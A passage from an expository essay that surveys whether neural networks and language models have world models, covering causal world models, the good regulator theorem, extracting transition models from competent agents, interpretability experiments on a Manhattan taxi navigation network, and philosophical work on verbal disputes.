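A transition model takes an action as input, so it can be used to predict the effects of interventions. In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) argue that the model's form matches Pearl's do-notation by construction, although they grant that a model trained on passive data may still learn false causes.

Kori and Russo (2026) state the condition precisely in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*. Their causal world model has observations, actions, a structured state, probabilities that connect these, and a utility that scores actions against a goal. For a robot at a table, the state would record where the red and blue blocks are and whether one is leaning on the other. The model infers the state from an image, predicts the state that an action leads to, and generates the next image from the predicted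 state.

The predicted effect of an action is causal only if the actions in the data were random, or if the state includes everything that influences both the choice of action and its result. Each action must also have some chance of occurring in each state. The walker who can see the door violates the condition on the state, because the door affects both the walker's choice and the result but isn't part of the state. A transition model trained on that walker's records learns that R always leads from B to C, so a planner using it would predict that R leads to C even when the door is closed. Models trained on recorded human play, such as Dreamer 4, might have the same fault, because a player may act on something seen a minute ago while the model's input covers only a few seconds.

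Kori and Russo also define what it means for data to determine such a model. Two models that number the blocks in opposite orders but agree on every prediction and decision count as the same. Models that differ about which variable causes which are different models, because they predict different effects of actions, and passive data often can't distinguish them. The paper is a proposal with no experiments, and its framework still assumes that the state includes every common cause.

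### Which changes are fair

A change to the world often changes how the input looks as well. Mitchell describes a network that played the Atari game Breakout well until researchers moved the paddle a few pixels up or down, when its performance collapsed. The move changed every image while hardly changing the rules of the game, so the network may have failed to recognise the paddle, which is a different fault from not having learned how the ball moves.

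A world can also change while the text it produces still looks familiar. After somebody closes the door between B and C, the walker's strings all look like RLRLRL, which the old rooms also allowed. When a language model reads the rules of a small world in words, a researcher can separate the effect of unfamiliar text from the effect of a changed world by first renaming the rooms while keeping the layout, and then changing the layout while keeping the names. If renaming alone causes the errors, they are little evidence about whether the model can work out the effects of a closed door. Invented worlds are also safer tests than famous questions, because a language model could answer the question about the Sun's mass correctly just by having read the answer, which takes only association.

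A tester can always find some change that defeats a network. Vafa and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorem, under which, roughly, no learner does better than any other on average across every function that could have produced the data. A failure therefore counts only against the claim that the network has a particular world model, whose states the tester has specified. They list the need to specify a model as a limitation of their method, because a researcher may not know which one to test for.

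Shi and colleagues accept only test cases that the environment can produce through its normal starting conditions and actions. On a block-pushing task with 12,016 such cases, their search method found a severe prediction failure in 54.7 percent of runs and random picks found one in 10.9 percent, with 64 trials each. Such a search favours extreme results, some of which are luck, so they reran the worst cases with new random seeds, and the errors were still high. They also warn that "validity does not imply prevalence", meaning that failures found this way prove that the model has gaps, but not that its users will often run into them.

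People fail tests of this kind as well. Mitchell writes that moving the paddle would probably not affect a human player, which is a plausible assumption but not a measurement. Most volunteers in the virtual version of Tolman's maze missed the direct path, and hardly anyone would conclude that they had no sense of space. Kepler would also have failed the force test. A claim that a network falls short of human understanding needs results from people on the same test, with the same information about what has changed.

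### Knowing the rules and using them

Alaswad and colleagues invented a game called FLUX to test language models in a world they had not seen before. Frontier language models played from rules given only as ordinary text, while other agents learned by reinforcement in a simulator built from the same rules. The reinforcement-learning agents won about 79 percent of their games and the language models about 11 percent. The language models made illegal moves, lost track of the position and failed to look far ahead.

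The win rates depend on more than prediction under change. The trained agents had practised in an exact simulator, while the language models had only read the rules. A language model could also predict the result of every move correctly and still lose because it plans badly. Similarly, Llama-4-Maverick did worse when it could consult a perfect copy of its environment. The case study was also small and covered only one game.

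A better test would score the steps separately. The researcher would first give the model a position and a move and ask for the next position, then change one rule and ask again, and only then let the model play. A model that gets the positions right and still loses can work out what the rules imply but uses that knowledge poorly. A model might also recite a rule correctly and then break it, so a quiz on the rules could give it too much credit. The illegal moves and failures to track the position in FLUX are therefore stronger evidence against a world model than the defeats, which poor planning alone could explain.

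## Inferring a model from an agent's competence

An agent that succeeds at enough different tasks may have to learn how its world works. Several theorems are attempts to make this idea exact. They suggest the criterion that a system has a world model if someone can extract an accurate one from its behaviour, which requires neither probes nor access to activations.

### The good regulator theorem

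Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, study regulators, which act to control the outcome of events in another system. One of their examples is a hunter firing at a pheasant. The bird's flight and the hunter's aim together determine the outcome. They call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*)

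Here *p*(*z*) is the probability of outcome *z*. The entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and it grows as the outcomes become more varied.

According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same event with the same action, so its actions are a function of the system's events. To prove this, suppose an optimal regulator responds to one event with either of two actions that lead to different outcomes. It could then make the more common outcome even more common by choosing one action more often. If that changed the probabilities of two outcomes from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.3, for example, the entropy would fall from 0.97 to 0.88 bits, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore mix only actions that lead to the same outcome, and it would still be optimal if it used only one of them.

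Conant and Ashby call this function a model of the system, even when it contains no information about the system. A hunter who never fires gets the same outcome every time, so the entropy of his outcomes is zero. That makes him an optimal regulator, because entropy measures how predictable the outcomes are and not whether anybody wants them. Yet he does the same thing however the bird flies, so his action contains no information about its flight. Despite the theorem's title, Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, though they consider those unnecessarily complex. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reports similar complaints about loose definitions of "model" and "goodness".

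The theorem's premises are also strict. The events must have stable probabilities, the regulator must be able to respond to the event itself, and it must be exactly optimal. Trained networks are seldom exactly optimal and often have access to only part of what they respond to, so it is understandable that Li and colleagues don't find the theorem useful for such networks.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) repairs the theorem by changing what "model" means. Its regulator only has to keep itself and its environment within a set of acceptable states. The paper proves that an observer can then always interpret the regulator's internal states as beliefs about the environment that the regulator updates consistently as it receives input. A belief here is a set of states that the environment might be in.

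Suppose a walker in the four rooms alternates R and L, and succeeds if it never walks into a wall. It needs two internal states, "go right next" and "go left next". If it starts in A, an observer can interpret the first as the belief that it is in A and the second as the belief that it is in B. But it would also succeed starting from B or C, so another observer could interpret the same states as "A, B or C" and "B, C or D". Virgo and colleagues accept this, and treat the model as part of an observer's interpretation, which may be trivial. Their theorem therefore covers even robots like Brooks's, but it shows little about what such a robot has learned.

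### Agents that can reach many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Jonathan Richens, David Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind require much more of the agent, and the model they extract is a transition model that anyone can check against the world. They assume an environment with these properties:

- It has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent always sees the current state.
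- The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, and does not change over time.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.

The agent receives a goal and chooses each action based on the goal and the history so far. A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or take a certain action, now, in the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be combined into a sequence, and the number of simple goals in it is its depth. The agent may also be given several alternative sequences, and it succeeds if it completes any one of them. The agent is competent up to depth *n* with failure rate *δ* if, for every goal of at most that depth, its chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance. With *δ* = 0.1, for example, it must succeed at least 81 percent of the time at a goal that the best policy achieves 90 percent of the time.

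Let *p* be the true probability that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s′*. The theorem says that the agent's choices determine an estimate *p̂* with an error of at most

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

for any *n* greater than 1. The error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle deeper goals. Even an agent that usually fails must reveal accurate probabilities if this guarantee covers deep enough goals.

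### Extracting one door

The proof supplies the extraction procedure, which amounts to offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose the door from B to C sticks, so that going right from B leads to C with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the walker in B. Walking into a wall also leaves it where it is. The walker starts in C, and an observer who doesn't know the probability sets it this goal:

- either go right first, and then get through the door at most *k* times in ten tries;
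- or go left first, and then get through the door more than *k* times in ten tries.

On each try, the walker goes right from B, and it has to find its way back to B between tries. Its first move commits it to one of the two options, so the observer can tell which one it treats as more likely to succeed. The observer repeats the question with larger values of *k*.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes | Chance of more than *k* | Best first move |
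|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | Left |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 | Left |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Right |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 | Right |

A perfect agent switches at *k* = 8. The procedure subtracts one half from *k* and divides by the number of tries, so the estimate is 7.5 / 10 = 0.75. With 100 tries the agent would switch at 80, and the estimate would be 0.795. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 might still go left at *k* = 8, because the 0.38 chance of success on the left is more than half the 0.62 chance on the right. It could not make the wrong choice at 7 or 9, so it would switch at 8 or 9, and the estimate would be 0.75 or 0.85.

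A goal with *N* tries has depth 2*N* + 1, so for a perfect agent the theorem allows an error of up to 0.13 with ten tries and 0.04 with 100. Rare events can go undetected. If the door opened once in a hundred tries, a perfect agent in the ten-try version would bet on "at most *k*" for every *k*, just as it would if the door never opened.

### Which agents escape

Richens, Abel and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about the next step, no procedure can use its choices to put any limits on the transition probabilities, even if those choices are optimal. For example, if L and R had the same effects in every room, either choice would be optimal for every next-step goal, whether the chance of reaching C was 0.1 or 0.9. Such an agent only has to know which action is best, whereas the bets above require an agent to compare different numbers of successes for the same action.

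The theorem also doesn't apply to a system that takes no goals, such as a network that only predicts a walker's moves. It gives no useful guarantee for an agent that does very well on most goals but almost always fails at a few, because the limit on the failure rate has to hold for every goal.

Richens, Abel and colleagues therefore tested whether a simpler version of the procedure works when the guarantee fails. They generated one random environment with 20 states and five actions, and trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour in it. Every agent failed completely at some goals. When the procedure used deep goals, the average error in the extracted probabilities was still only 0.031 for agents trained on 10,000 steps, compared with 0.155 for those trained on 500. These agents learned an explicit transition model and planned with it, though the procedure used only their choices.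 The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model known to be there, but it does not test whether agents trained without an explicit model develop one.

### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. The original proof requires an agent that always makes the same choice in the same situation. An agent that chooses at random can hedge, and if its failure rate is 0.5 it can toss a coin on every bet and reveal nothing. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5 and looks at which first move the agent is more likely to make. With *N* tries, the error is then at most

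√(2*p*(1 − *p*)*L* / *N*) + 2*L* / (3*N*) + 1 / *N*, where *L* = ln(2(1 − *δ*) / (1 − 2*δ*))

For the sticking door and a failure rate of 0.2, allowing random choices raises the extracted model's maximum error from 0.14 to 0.34 with ten tries, but only from 0.014 to 0.019 with 1,000 tries. If an agent can handle deep enough goals, its choices still reveal the probabilities, even if some of them are random.

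Cifuentes proves a stranger result for hidden states, that the same bound holds even if all states look alike to the agent. In the example, a walker that sees nothing could wander at random after its first move, because sooner or later it will be in B and go right. The walker needs to know the door's probability to choose its first move, but it never needs to know its own location. It can also win the bet without realising it, because whoever set the goal counts the successes.

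This works only because the goals refer to the true rooms. If they referred to what the walker sees, a walker that sees nothing could be optimal without knowing anything about the door. Cifuentes also warns that the result might fail if the agent had to reach its goals quickly, since wandering would no longer be the best strategy. So the extension shows only that an agent with limited senses must learn the hidden states if somebody else judges its success by those states and there is no time limit.

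He also simplifies the bets. A goal with only two sequences is enough, such as "get through the door seven times in a row, or fail on the first try". For the sticking door, the chances are 0.210 and 0.2, so a perfect agent bets on the seven successes. If the goal asks for eight successes instead, their chance is only 0.168, and the agent switches to betting on the first failure. An observer who sees both choices can calculate that the probability of getting through on each try lies between 0.797 and 0.812, a much narrower range than the ten-try bets gave.

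### The table of right moves

A table that lists the best action for every history and every goal up to some depth is a perfectly competent agent, so the procedure extracts an accurate transition model from it. By the extraction criterion, the table has a world model, yet Li and colleagues deny that a table of noughts-and-crosses positions is a model of the game. They look at a network's internals because debates about world models are mostly about how systems work, and in particular whether they will perform well outside the test conditions. The table, for example, has no entry for a goal one step deeper than those it covers.

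One reply is that such a table could not exist, so a real agent that handles all of these goals must compute its answers. In the four rooms, there are more than 10¹⁰⁰ goals of depth 21 with two alternatives, and Cifuentes notes that the number of goals with any number of alternatives grows far faster.

That reply works against the full table, but the extraction uses only part of it. The four rooms have 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 combinations of room, move and next room, and ten bets on each make 320 questions. A 320-row table giving only the first move for each bet would yield the same transition model as a perfect agent, but it would be useless for anything else because it contains no second move. A successful extraction therefore shows that the answers contain the information, but not that the system is competent or computes anything. Even where size rules out a table, the agent might rely on many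 narrow rules, like those in the Othello network, instead of a single transition model.

The other reply is that it doesn't matter how a system stores the information. Several proposals for making AI safe require an accurate model of the agent's environment, for instance to check whether a plan is dangerous. Richens, Abel and colleagues point out that capable agents may operate in environments that people can't model. People could then extract a model from the agent, and it would be most accurate for the agents that are best at long tasks, where the risks are greatest. A safety engineer who wants to know where a door leads can use the extracted probabilities whether they came from a table or a planner.

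This is a good argument for extracting models, but it covers only part of what an overseer needs. The extracted model describes the world, while predicting an agent's mistakes requires the agent's own model of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers the agent's model, errors included, if the agent acts almost optimally according to that model. This result assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't be evidence that one exists. The procedure also needs a separate series of bets for every possible transition, which is easy for 32 transitions but not for a city or a conversation.

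### When competence is enough

A judge can rely on behaviour if the claim is only that a system's behaviour contains accurate information about how its world works. The judge can run the procedure and compare the extracted probabilities with what actually happens, for example by trying the sticking door a hundred times. There is no need to establish the failure rate, which would mean testing every goal. The procedure does require a world with known states and a system that accepts goals of the right form. A high benchmark score is not a substitute, because a benchmark usually covers a narrow set of goals, and the theorem doesn't cover an agent that is good only at those.

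An agent's competence doesn't show how it works internally. Richens, Abel and colleagues say their theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. To show planning, a researcher would have to find the model in the activations, change it, and check whether the agent's choices change accordingly. The theorem does imply that there is a model to find. The activations determine the agent's choices, so they must contain any model that can be recovered from those choices, though a linear probe might not find it.

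Claims about an altered world also need more evidence. An agent needs less knowledge to reach many goals in a fixed building than to cope with changes to it. Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem links the ability to cope with changes to a causal model. An agent that passes every bet about the sticking door may therefore still go wrong after somebody rehangs it.

Failure is harder to interpret than success. An agent might know exactly how often the door sticks and still lose its bets because it miscalculates the odds. The procedure would then return a bad model, though a probe could find the knowledge that the agent's behaviour doesn't reveal.

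## Applying every test to one network: the Manhattan taxi model

Researchers have run most of these tests on the taxi network trained on random walks, and it passes some and fails others. Most of the evidence from inside the network comes from a September 2026 preprint by Beckmann and colleagues. The 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues appeared at NeurIPS, a peer-reviewed conference, and they do not seem to have replied to the newer paper in print.

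The world here is the street map that the random walks follow, which doesn't show traffic or later street closures.

### Reading and moving the taxi's position

To find the pattern for an intersection, Beckmann and colleagues averaged the network's activations over many visits there and subtracted the average over all intersections. They call the result the intersection's feature. They decoded a new position by finding the intersection with the nearest average. At layer 18 this gave the right answer 99.7 percent of the time on new rides, slightly better than a linear probe. In a further test covering 4,497 intersections, accuracy was at least 90 percent for 99.6 percent of them and 78 percent for the worst.

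Decoding succeeds here for nontrivial reasons. In the 2024 study, a probe on an untrained network found the intersection only 10 percent of the time. The legal moves alone don't identify the intersection either, because the 4,516 intersections with a feature share only 104 different sets of legal moves.

Beckmann and colleagues test causal use with an edit they call teleportation. Suppose the taxi is one block west of its destination, so the right move is east. They subtract 1.5 times the feature for the taxi's corner from the activations at layer 11 and add 1.5 times the feature for the corner one block south of the destination. If the network uses the position, its top prediction should change to north.

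The edit worked in at least one situation, a lenient standard, for 99.3 percent of the 4,202 testable intersections. It worked in more than half of the situations for 94.0 percent of intersections, and in all of them for 65.8 percent. On a sample of 200 situations, the success rate was 93 percent, compared with 8 percent for features of randomly chosen intersections and zero without an edit.

### Streets and a running position

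A network could learn which turns are legal at each corner without learning where they lead. So Beckmann and colleagues ran a test like the one for the four rooms, where reading an R should turn the pattern for room B into the pattern for room C. They inserted one intersection's feature, gave the network a move, and checked which of the 4,516 features grew most. They replaced the prompt's other activations with averages so that no particular ride could influence the result. The feature for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6 percent of 8,934 streets and was among the top five for 93.3 percent.

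They also trained eight linear probes, one per move, to predict the feature of the intersection that the move would reach. The probes were 89.2 percent accurate at intersections left out of their training, even for moves the taxi did not take. Probes trained on shuffled answers scored 0.03 percent. Some of this success could come from geometry, because latitude and longitude can also be decoded linearly from the features (*R*² = 0.988), and a probe could find the next corner by shifting the coordinates one block. The first test avoids this objection because it relies on the network's own computation.

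The network also keeps a running record of the taxi's position. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the position information from the activations at earlier moves, the accuracy of decoding the current intersection fell from 99.8 to 14.8 percent on rides of about 30 moves. Removing the information about which moves the taxi had made left it at 99.0 percent. The network mostly works out the current position from recent ones, though a transformer could have recomputed it from the list of moves each time. The last six positions are enough for 91.7 percent accuracy.

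### The goal compass

To reach a destination, the network also needs a direction to travel in. Beckmann and colleagues sorted positions into 16 groups by the compass bearing of the destination, averaged the activations in each group, and combined the averages into two axes. The angle of the activations in the plane of these axes gives the bearing, with a median error of 18.1 degrees at layer 16. They call this the goal compass. When they set it to a chosen bearing for up to 12 moves, the taxi travelled in that direction, again with a median error of 18.1 degrees.

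Without the compass, the network still makes legal moves but reaches the destination far less often. A single score would mix these two abilities. On rides that began 18 to 32 moves from the destination, the share that reached it fell from 94 to 23 percent, while more than 99 percent of moves were still legal. Removing a random plane instead had no effect. So the network uses its record of the current intersection to favour legal moves, and the compass to choose among them.

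Another direction in the activations controls how much the taxi wanders. The network was trained on random walks, and its rides that reach their destination are normally 3.72 times as long as the shortest path. Pushing the activations along this direction cut that ratio to 1.26, while the share of rides ending at the right place fell from 95 to 89 percent. The network can therefore find short routes, although its training never rewarded it for taking them.

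### How a wrong corner becomes an illegal move

The network also fails in what Beckmann and colleagues call the stress test, where it gives directions between random pairs of places, as it did for the 2024 map drawings. It makes an illegal move on 8.5 percent of rides and reaches the destination on 81 percent. When a tester replaces three quarters of its choices with the legal move the network ranks lowest, the share of rides with an illegal move rises to 25.6 percent. The proposed explanation for these failures has four parts.

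The network stores the map's intersections as overlapping features, an arrangement researchers call superposition. Just 244 dimensions hold 90 percent of the features' variation. The average angle between a feature and its nearest neighbour is 48.1 degrees, so a signal for one intersection also registers at about 67 percent strength on the nearest feature.

The overlap matters less when the signal for the true position is strong. One of the repairs raises weak signals to a strength of 509, where the nearest neighbour reads about 340 and the true intersection leads by 169. If the signal drops to 244, the lead shrinks to 81. Random activity in the same dimensions typically adds a reading of about 50, and more on some of the thousands of other features, so a wrong intersection can end up with the highest reading.

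The signal is weakest in situations that training hardly covered. It weakens as the destination gets farther away, and it drops sharply when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. These states make up 0.1 percent of the states in rides like the training data and 5.4 percent of the states in the stress test, but they account for 57.4 percent of the stress-test rides that end in an illegal move.

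Most slips still do no harm, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar features. In a mild slip, the mistaken intersection usually allows the same moves as the true one. The network recovers its position within five moves in about two thirds of these cases. With a weaker signal, the mistaken intersection may share only a third of its legal moves with the true one. The network then predicts a turn that would be legal at the mistaken intersection but not where the taxi is.

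Beckmann and colleagues tested this account by causing the fault themselves. When they weakened the signal and added noise in states where the network had the right position, it began to predict illegal moves. When they pushed other correct states towards a wrong intersection, up to 48 percent of the top predictions became illegal, and all of those moves would have been legal at the wrong intersection.

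The network fails the compression test in a similar way. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 of the test's pairs of routes. The position decoded correctly after both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination from at most four moves away to at least 61, the score fell sharply and illegal moves rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand. The position at the end of both routes still decoded correctly in 99.8 percent of cases, so the failures arise during the long continuations. A low score is still a failure of coherence, because the network gives different predictions after equivalent routes, but it doesn't show that the network mistook where the routes ended.

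### What the repairs restored

If a weak position signal causes the errors, strengthening it should remove them. Beckmann and colleagues added the feature for the true intersection to the layer 11 activations after every move.

| Test | Before | After | Share of the shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress rides without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Rides that arrive despite forced detours | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
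| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

All three scores rose, which supports the explanation, but on two of the tests most of the shortfall remained. More precise edits at the moment of failure did better. In the stress test, clearing the noise from the position dimensions removed 63 to 90 percent of the probability on illegal moves, depending on the type of failure. These edits help diagnose the fault but can't fix it, because they require the researcher to know the taxi's true position.

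### The verdicts side by side

| Criterion | Test | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable state | Nearest average, layer 18 | 99.6% of intersections at 90% accuracy or better | Passes |
| Causal use | Teleportation edit | Works at least once for 99.3% of intersections, always for 65.8% | Passes, with exceptions |
| Transitions inside the network | Insert a feature, then a move | Correct next intersection first for 76.6% of streets | Mostly passes |
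| Transitions inside the network | Probe for the next intersection | 89.2% | Mostly passes |
| Coherence: different states | Distinction (2024) | Precision 0.99, recall 1.00 | Passes, though the test rarely compared neighbouring corners |
| Coherence: same state | Compression | 0.983 for near destinations, 0.167 for far ones | Passes near, fails far |
| Coherence: whole rides | Stress test | Illegal move on 8.5% of rides | Fails on some long rides |
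| Prediction under change | Forced detours | Illegal move on 25.6% of rides | Weak, and no street closed |
| Inference from competence | Extraction from choices | None | Does not apply |

Neither team removed a street and told the network about it, so the detour test only partly substitutes for testing prediction under change. Extracting a world model from an agent's choices requires an agent that accepts complex goals with alternatives, but this network accepts only a destination.

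### Does the network represent the streets?

Beckmann and colleagues hold that the network meets the two philosophical conditions of structural correspondence and exploitation. Each feature stands for an intersection, and the move N turns one feature into another when a street runs north from the first intersection to the second. This correspondence is accurate for roughly three quarters of the streets by the stricter test. The researchers fixed the features by averaging over visits before testing them on streets, so they couldn't pick whatever relation happened to fit, and Newman's objection has little force here.

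To show exploitation, Beckmann and colleagues rely on teleportation, which is weaker evidence than it looks. It shows that the network uses the position, but Shea also requires the system to be sensitive to the relation between its states. A teleported taxi one block from its destination could pick the right move by combining the compass with the list of legal turns, without using the street that joins the two corners. The running position is better evidence. To get from the last position to the current one, the network has to apply a move to an intersection and arrive at the right neighbour, which uses exactly the relation in question. When its record of past positions is missing, it loses the current position. Beckmann and colleagues say they have not shown that the network uses the latitude and longitude in the features.

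### A good map badly used, or no dependable model?

The evidence for a good map is that the network's errors concentrate in states that training almost never included. The intersection features still work in those states, and strengthening them reduces the errors. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues showed that random mistakes could not explain the distorted map they drew. That result does not rule out a good map, because the errors that Beckmann and colleagues found are not random. A network that mistakes one intersection for another gives turns that fit the wrong one, and such errors could distort a drawn map more than random ones do. Redrawing the map from the repaired network's rides would test this.

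The case against calling it a dependable model is also strong. A passenger relies on the directions and can't use a map that only a researcher with the right tools can read. Rides of 32 moves are ordinary trips across Manhattan, even if they were unusual in training. The repairs work because the researchers supply the position that the network was supposed to track. Many of the errors come from overlap between features, which is part of how the network stores the map, so the map and its use are hard to separate completely. By the strict 2024 definition, the network has clearly not recovered the streets.

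On the present evidence, the 2024 paper was right about the directions but wrong to infer from them that the map is incoherent. A short period of extra training on long rides with distant destinations could test this conclusion. If the map is sound and only the tracking is weak, the training should greatly reduce illegal moves while barely changing the street test scores. If the directions improve only when the street scores also rise, the map was worse than it seemed. Beckmann and colleagues expect such training data to help but have not tried it.

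### World modeling as a set of capacities

Beckmann and colleagues propose studying a network's "world modeling", meaning its separate capacities for representing an environment, tracking a position in it and choosing where to go, instead of asking whether it has a world model. They compared five taxi networks on each capacity. Two are smaller networks from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025), trained on six passes through the random walks instead of one. One of these two also learned to predict its next activations from its current ones and the next token, a method called next-latent prediction.

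| Network | Intersections decoded | Teleportation | Streets (probe) | Compass error | Arrives despite detours | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 25.8° | 0.0% | 0.101 |
| Shortest paths with delays | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 23.2° | 0.2% | 0.054 |
| Random walks, large | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 18.1° | 63.1% | 0.524 |
| Random walks, small | 99.7% | 88.5% | 81.9% | 17.3° | 77.5% | 0.523 |
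| Random walks, small, next-latent | 99.9% | 87.1% | 94.8% | 17.6° | 78.5% | 0.556 |

(Teleportation here is the share of intersections for which the edit works in more than half of the situations.)

A network can have some of these capacities without the others. The networks trained on shortest paths have a working compass but little of the map. The large random-walk network does better on teleportation than the two small ones, but it copes worse with detours because it loses its position more often. The capacities also develop at different times. Beckmann and colleagues retrained a small network on random walks and tested it during training. After 1,500 of 300,000 training steps, it predicted the complete set of legal moves at 87 percent of intersections, but only 9 percent of intersections could be decoded with 90 percent accuracy. It had grouped the intersections by their legal moves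 before it could tell them apart. In their 2025 experiments, Vafa and colleagues treated such grouping as a sign that a network lacks the true state, but here the groups largely survived after the network had learned to distinguish the intersections.

The decoding column understates how well the taxi's position can be read from the shortest-path network. In a separate test, a linear probe found the position 92.3 percent of the time, compared with 53.9 percent for the nearest-average method. But edits based on the probe moved the taxi in only 20.5 percent of cases. The position seems to be readable in that network without having much influence on its moves, so judging the network by a probe alone would have overrated it.

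The compression column also needs caution. Teoh and colleagues reported 0.65 and 0.71 for the two small networks, while Beckmann and colleagues measured 0.523 and 0.556 on the released copies. The two teams' scores for the same network differ by more than either team's scores for the two networks. The score can also mislead about training progress. After 200 training steps the retrained network scored 0.404, though only 1.8 percent of its stress rides avoided illegal moves, because a network's continuations can be consistent but wrong.

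### What one taxi network can show about language models

The taxi network's domain is unusually convenient to study. It has a few thousand places and eight moves, and each move from a given place has only one possible result. The researchers could find each intersection's feature only because they had a record of the taxi's location at every step of every ride. Ordinary text comes with no such record, though the procedure might work for a small domain such as a board game described in words.

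The result may not carry over to another network of the same design. The large random-walk network has a usable map, while the network trained on shortest paths with delays has almost none, though both have the same architecture. Random walks cover the legal turns at each corner far more evenly than purposeful rides do. Text is also purposeful and leaves out what writers take for granted, but it describes the same things from many sides. The taxi experiments don't show which of these matters more.

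If the preprint's findings hold up, though, this one example shows that a network can give incoherent directions while its activations contain a faithful map. A language model's wrong answers about a city would then not prove by themselves that it has no map of that city. Only tests on language models can show how often they give wrong answers despite having a map.

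## Deciding whether a disagreement is only about words

Two people could agree on every score measured for the taxi network and still disagree about whether it has a world model. Unless they expect different results from some further test, they disagree only about what to call it. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute verbal when it arises entirely because the parties disagree about what a word means.

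One of his examples comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the trunk between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left, because the squirrel turns as he walks. The disagreement ends once people separate the two meanings.

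A dispute can be partly verbal, if the parties disagree about both a word and some fact. People may also agree only verbally, by accepting the same sentence while meaning different things by it. Whether "do language models have world models?" is a verbal question depends on who is arguing and what else they agree on.

### Barring the word

Chalmers's test is to bar the disputed word and have the parties look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about. That sentence must be part of the original dispute, meaning that settling it would lead reasonable people to settle the original too. If they find one, the dispute is at least partly about facts. For example, people who stop saying "murderer" can still disagree about whether the accused used the knife. But people who stop saying "planet" may find that they agree about everything else to do with Pluto.

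For questions of the form "What is X?", David Chalmers suggests replacing X with X₁ and X₂, one for each side's definition. If one side defines a world model as a decodable state and the other as a transition model, they can call these world models₁ and world models₂ and check whether they still disagree about either.

The restated claims may contain other disputed words, so the parties may have to repeat the procedure. After barring "world model", they usually have to bar "represents" next. This leaves them with a list of probe scores, effects of edits and facts about training. Some philosophers would object that the list leaves out what they were arguing about. Fenoglio, for example, thinks that correctness depends on a human practice of giving reasons.

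Chalmers allows that some real disagreements can't be stated without the disputed word. If a language's only moral word were "good", for example, its speakers couldn't state their moral disagreements without it. He thinks such exceptions are rare and arise only for especially basic concepts. Whether "represents" expresses such a concept is debatable, but "world model" probably doesn't, since nearly everyone who uses it can say what they mean in other words.

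The test can also miss some merely verbal disputes. Vermeulen (2018) argues in *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness* that this happens with accounts like Chalmers's, which focus on the meaning of the disputed sentence. A disagreement that survives the test is therefore good but not conclusive evidence of a factual question. The parties can strengthen that evidence by naming an experiment for which they predict different results.

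### Better words, and quarrels over words

Parties who find that they agree on the facts may still want to know which definition to adopt. Rudolf Carnap described in 1950 how scientists replace a vague everyday concept with a more exact one, a process he called explication. In his example, zoologists replaced the old concept of "fish", an animal that lives in water, with one that excludes whales. The new concept was better because zoologists could state more general truths with it, not because anyone had discovered that the old one was false.

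Carnap asked that an explication, a concept meant to replace an old one, be similar to the old concept, exact, fruitful (meaning that it appears in many general laws) and, if possible, simple. An explication can be a poor choice, but it can't be false. Li and colleagues' definition, which requires two maps to agree, and Vafa and colleagues' definition, which requires recovering an automaton, are both exact explications of "world model". How fruitful they are depends on the purpose. A definition based on decodable states helps researchers explain what happens inside a network, while one based on transitions helps engineers build a planner.

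In 2013, David Plunkett and Tim Sundell set out the idea of metalinguistic negotiation, in which people use a word to argue about how everyone should use it. They discuss a radio argument, reported by the philosopher Peter Ludlow, over whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of great athletes. The people arguing all knew how fast the horse had run, but they disagreed about whether "athlete" should cover horses, which mattered because being on the list was an honour.

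In his lecture slides *World Models*, LeCun writes that world models "should not be" world simulators, digital twins, generative models or video generation systems, and should be predictors that take actions into account and work in an abstract space. He may mean this partly as advice about what to build. But developers already call their video generators world models, so he is also telling them to stop using the term that way.

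### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun made his case repeatedly in 2026. In a lecture at Brown, he said that today's systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He added that almost no agentic systems, which act on a user's behalf, can predict the results of their actions.

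In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun defines a world model as a causal model of "state, action, next state". Someone who has one can specify a goal and search for actions that lead to it. He argues that a "pure LLM" does no such search, so its developers have to train it for every situation it may meet, and it gives nonsense when a question falls outside that training. In his slides he puts agents based on language models in a class that maps each state straight to an action, with "no way to imagine the effect of actions".

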